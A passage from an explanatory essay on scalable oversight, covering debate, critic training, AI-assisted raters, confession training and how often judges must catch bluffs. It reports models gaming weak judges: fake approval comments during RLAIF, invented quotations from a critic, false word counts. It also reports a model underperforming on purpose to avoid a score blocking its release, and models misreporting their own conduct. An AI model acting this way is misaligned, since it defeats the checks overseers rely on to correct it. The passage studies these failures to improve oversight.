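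The group that began about 10 points behind finished about 9 points ahead. Each group apparently had only 80 to 90 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance, and 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on claims about COVID-19 and found a difference in the same direction. Among people with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of judgments went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a conversation with one adviser.

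Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

These debaters did not know what the judge believed, which is one of the conditions under which accountability helps people. In the earlier experiments on moral dilemmas, models often switched to the judge's side when they were told the judge's views and allowed to choose a side.

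### Training with a critic

A judge that does well in a single test may do worse once a model has trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore used debate in the training itself. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model, without seeing the answer key, judged whether the answers were right. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on every problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

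Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The solver had learned to write comments as if it were the judge and had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

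With the critic, these comments did not appear, and the judge remained about as good at recognising right answers. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. This gain is small. In practice, it matters more that the accuracy lasted as training continued, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

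Debate can stop the solver's bluffs from passing while teaching the critic to bluff. The critic had no more reason to be truthful than the solver did. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward by attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, so they limited it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply undid part of the damage.

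A critic also helps little if it knows no more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on code and logic problems, debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge alone. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening verdict, and later replies made no difference.

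### When help makes raters worse

A critic can also help human raters without a debate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques, though those tasks were fairly simple. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people reviewed a model's answers to mathematics questions from a Chinese university entrance exam. The model was right 46% of the time. People who critiqued its answers reached the right one 53% of the time, and people who reviewed its critiques did so 56% of the time.

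Other forms of help lead raters to repeat the model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When Claude suggested three possible answers with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%. With a different method and a Gemini model, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

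Raters are there to catch the model's errors, and they now caught far fewer of them. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the model got right, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have missed the decline. The comparison between groups was not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges who see the output of an AI system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Since agreeing with such a system is usually right, a rater may have little reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

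### Showing the source but not the verdict

Raters cannot defer to a verdict they never see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, and built an AI system that checked the same sentences by searching the web. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

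Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of people different parts of the checker's output for these hard sentences. Only one version reliably improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It included the web searches and quotes from the pages they found, but not the checker's reasoning or verdict. When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

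Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing another group two arguments for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate, made no clear difference in either case.

The best overall method, which was right 91.3% of the time, accepted the checker's verdict when the checker's confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people who could see the evidence. After more practice, however, people checking sentences on their own were right 82.7% of the time, and the quoted passages no longer helped them. Showing them the full output with the checker's confidence now made them less accurate.

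This comes close to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock described. The raters wanted an accurate verdict, did not know the checker's opinion, and had to consider the grounds for the claim. But Jain and colleagues measured only the raters and did not train a model on their ratings, so it is unclear how long the raters would keep their advantage against a model rewarded for winning their approval. Such a model might learn to attach real quotations that don't quite support its claims.

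### Making answers easier to check

Developers could also change the answers so that the same judge can catch more errors. Kenton and colleagues tried a simple version without a critic, requiring the solver to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary training and then fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. The test is weak evidence about training for verifiability in general, because the judge still had to approve only the final answer and nothing rewarded the solver for writing steps that a judge could confirm.

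A stricter rule for the shop would require the chatbot to quote the entry behind each claim about a phone. A program could compare each quotation with the listing and reject any that were invented. If an entry were blank, the chatbot would have nothing to quote. The rule would not prevent paltering, because a chatbot can quote the listing accurately and leave out the drawback. It also applies only where there is a trusted document to quote.

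### Rewarding a separate confession

An admission of a bluff may be easier to check than the bluff itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and any doubts or difficult choices. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a guess doesn't lower the model's reward.

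In one test, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, even when the count was wrong. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

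Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with an example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge into accepting a bad solution. Training on the answer then rewards tricking the judge. The judge of the model's confession may also accept a false report half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so. If the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

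Bluffs should be easy to confess for the same reason. A chatbot that has said yes about a blank 5G entry still has that entry in its context, and the judge can look at it too. A sincere mistake is harder to confess because the model hasn't detected anything to admit. This fits OpenAI's results, in which most of the failures that the model did not confess came from real confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected an error.

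Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had a 4.4% chance of misbehaving without confessing. The share of misbehaviour that this represents depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 60% of cases, it failed to confess about 7% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in 20%, it failed to confess 22%. Training also seemed to make confessions worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a score that would prevent its release. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them. They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

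Without such training, models' statements about their own conduct can be nearly worthless. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in described situations. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. A confession has two advantages over these predictions, because it concerns one particular answer and the model can reread that answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites another method, which taught models to admit factual mistakes. When tested, those models also admitted to hidden aims.

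Tetlock's participants became defensive when they had to explain a position they had already taken. Confession training avoids giving the model a similar incentive only because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a successful bluff earns 1 point, admitting it earns another, and denying it earns that second point half the time. Admitting the bluff then earns 2 points in total, and denying it earns 1.5 on average. If the developer deducts 2 points from any answer the model admits was a bluff, admitting it earns 0 and denying it still earns 1.5.

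An unfounded answer still earns its reward when the model confesses to it, so confessions don't stop such answers from passing. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. They could still help a company decide which answers to withhold or send to an expert.

### How much checking is enough?

A check doesn't have to catch every bluff if being caught costs enough. Suppose "I don't know" scores 0, a bluff gains g points if it passes and loses L points if the judge catches it, and c is the chance of being caught. The average score from bluffing is:

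(1 − c) × g − c × L

This falls below zero when:

c > g ÷ (g + L)

If a successful bluff gains 1 point, the check has to catch the following share of bluffs:

| Points lost when caught | Share of bluffs the check must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even 100% only makes bluffing equal to "I don't know" |
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 25% |
| 9 | More than 10% |
| 99 | More than 1% |

After RLHF, human judges in one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues caught about 30% of wrong answers. At that rate, the penalty for being caught would have to be more than 2.3 times the gain from passing. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters chose the right answer on 36.7% of the questions the model got wrong. If they caught only those errors, the penalty would have to be more than 1.7 times the gain. The model's suggestions reduced the raters' share of right answers on these questions to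 20.6%, which would raise the threshold to 3.9 times the gain.

The penalty must be larger when some bluffs turn out to be true, because c is the share of all bluffs that are caught, and a check for wrong answers doesn't catch the true ones. If 60% of a model's bluffs are right and the check catches every wrong one, c is only 40%, and the penalty has to be more than 1.5 times the gain.

Developers could also check a few answers very thoroughly. If experts examine 5% of answers, chosen at random, and catch 90% of the bluffs they see, c is 4.5% and the penalty must be more than 21 times the gain. Such heavy penalties are safe only if the experts rarely reject a good answer. Let e be the chance that the check wrongly penalises a well-founded answer. Giving that answer is worthwhile only if e is below g ÷ (g + L), so the penalty has to satisfy both conditions:

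e < g ÷ (g + L) < c

Suppose a hurried judge rejects 30% of bluffs and 20% of well-founded answers. The penalty for a rejected answer then has to be between 2.3 and 4 times the gain from an accepted one. If the penalty is smaller, the model scores better by bluffing than by saying "I don't know". If it is larger, the model scores better by saying "I don't know" even when it has a well-founded answer. If the judge rejects both kinds of answer equally often, no penalty will discourage bluffs without also discouraging well-founded answers.

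A high average catch rate can also hide bluffs that the judge can never catch. Suppose the judge catches every bluff about 80% of topics, such as features that it can look up, and none about the other 20%, such as how well a phone will work in five years. Take a penalty of 1 point, a gain of 1 point, and a model that bluffs half the time on both kinds of topic before training. If β, the strength of the optimisation, is 5, the idealised RLHF formula gives these rates of bluffing:

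| | Before training | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the judge can check | 50% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| Topics the judge can't check | 50% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

On topics that the judge can't check, c is 0, so the penalty never applies and doesn't discourage bluffing. Training with a penalty of 1 removes most bluffs overall, but nearly doubles their rate where nobody can detect them. The judge caught 80% of bluffs before training and catches less than 3% of those that remain, although its abilities haven't changed.

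Optimising a model against a fallible check can teach it to satisfy the check. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the solver without a critic, and its wrong answers became harder for the same judge to recognise.

Better evidence can deter bluffing when a larger penalty cannot. At the end of a chat, the shop's customer has almost no chance of catching a false claim about 5G. A customer who bought the phone for its 5G is almost certain to catch the claim after the purchase, so even a small penalty at that point would discourage the bluff. For claims that no check can test, the training should at least not reward a confident answer more than "I don't know".

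Developers also need to measure c on the finished model, because the original model's bluffs are easier to catch. They could do this by having experts recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, with more time and better sources than the judge had in training.
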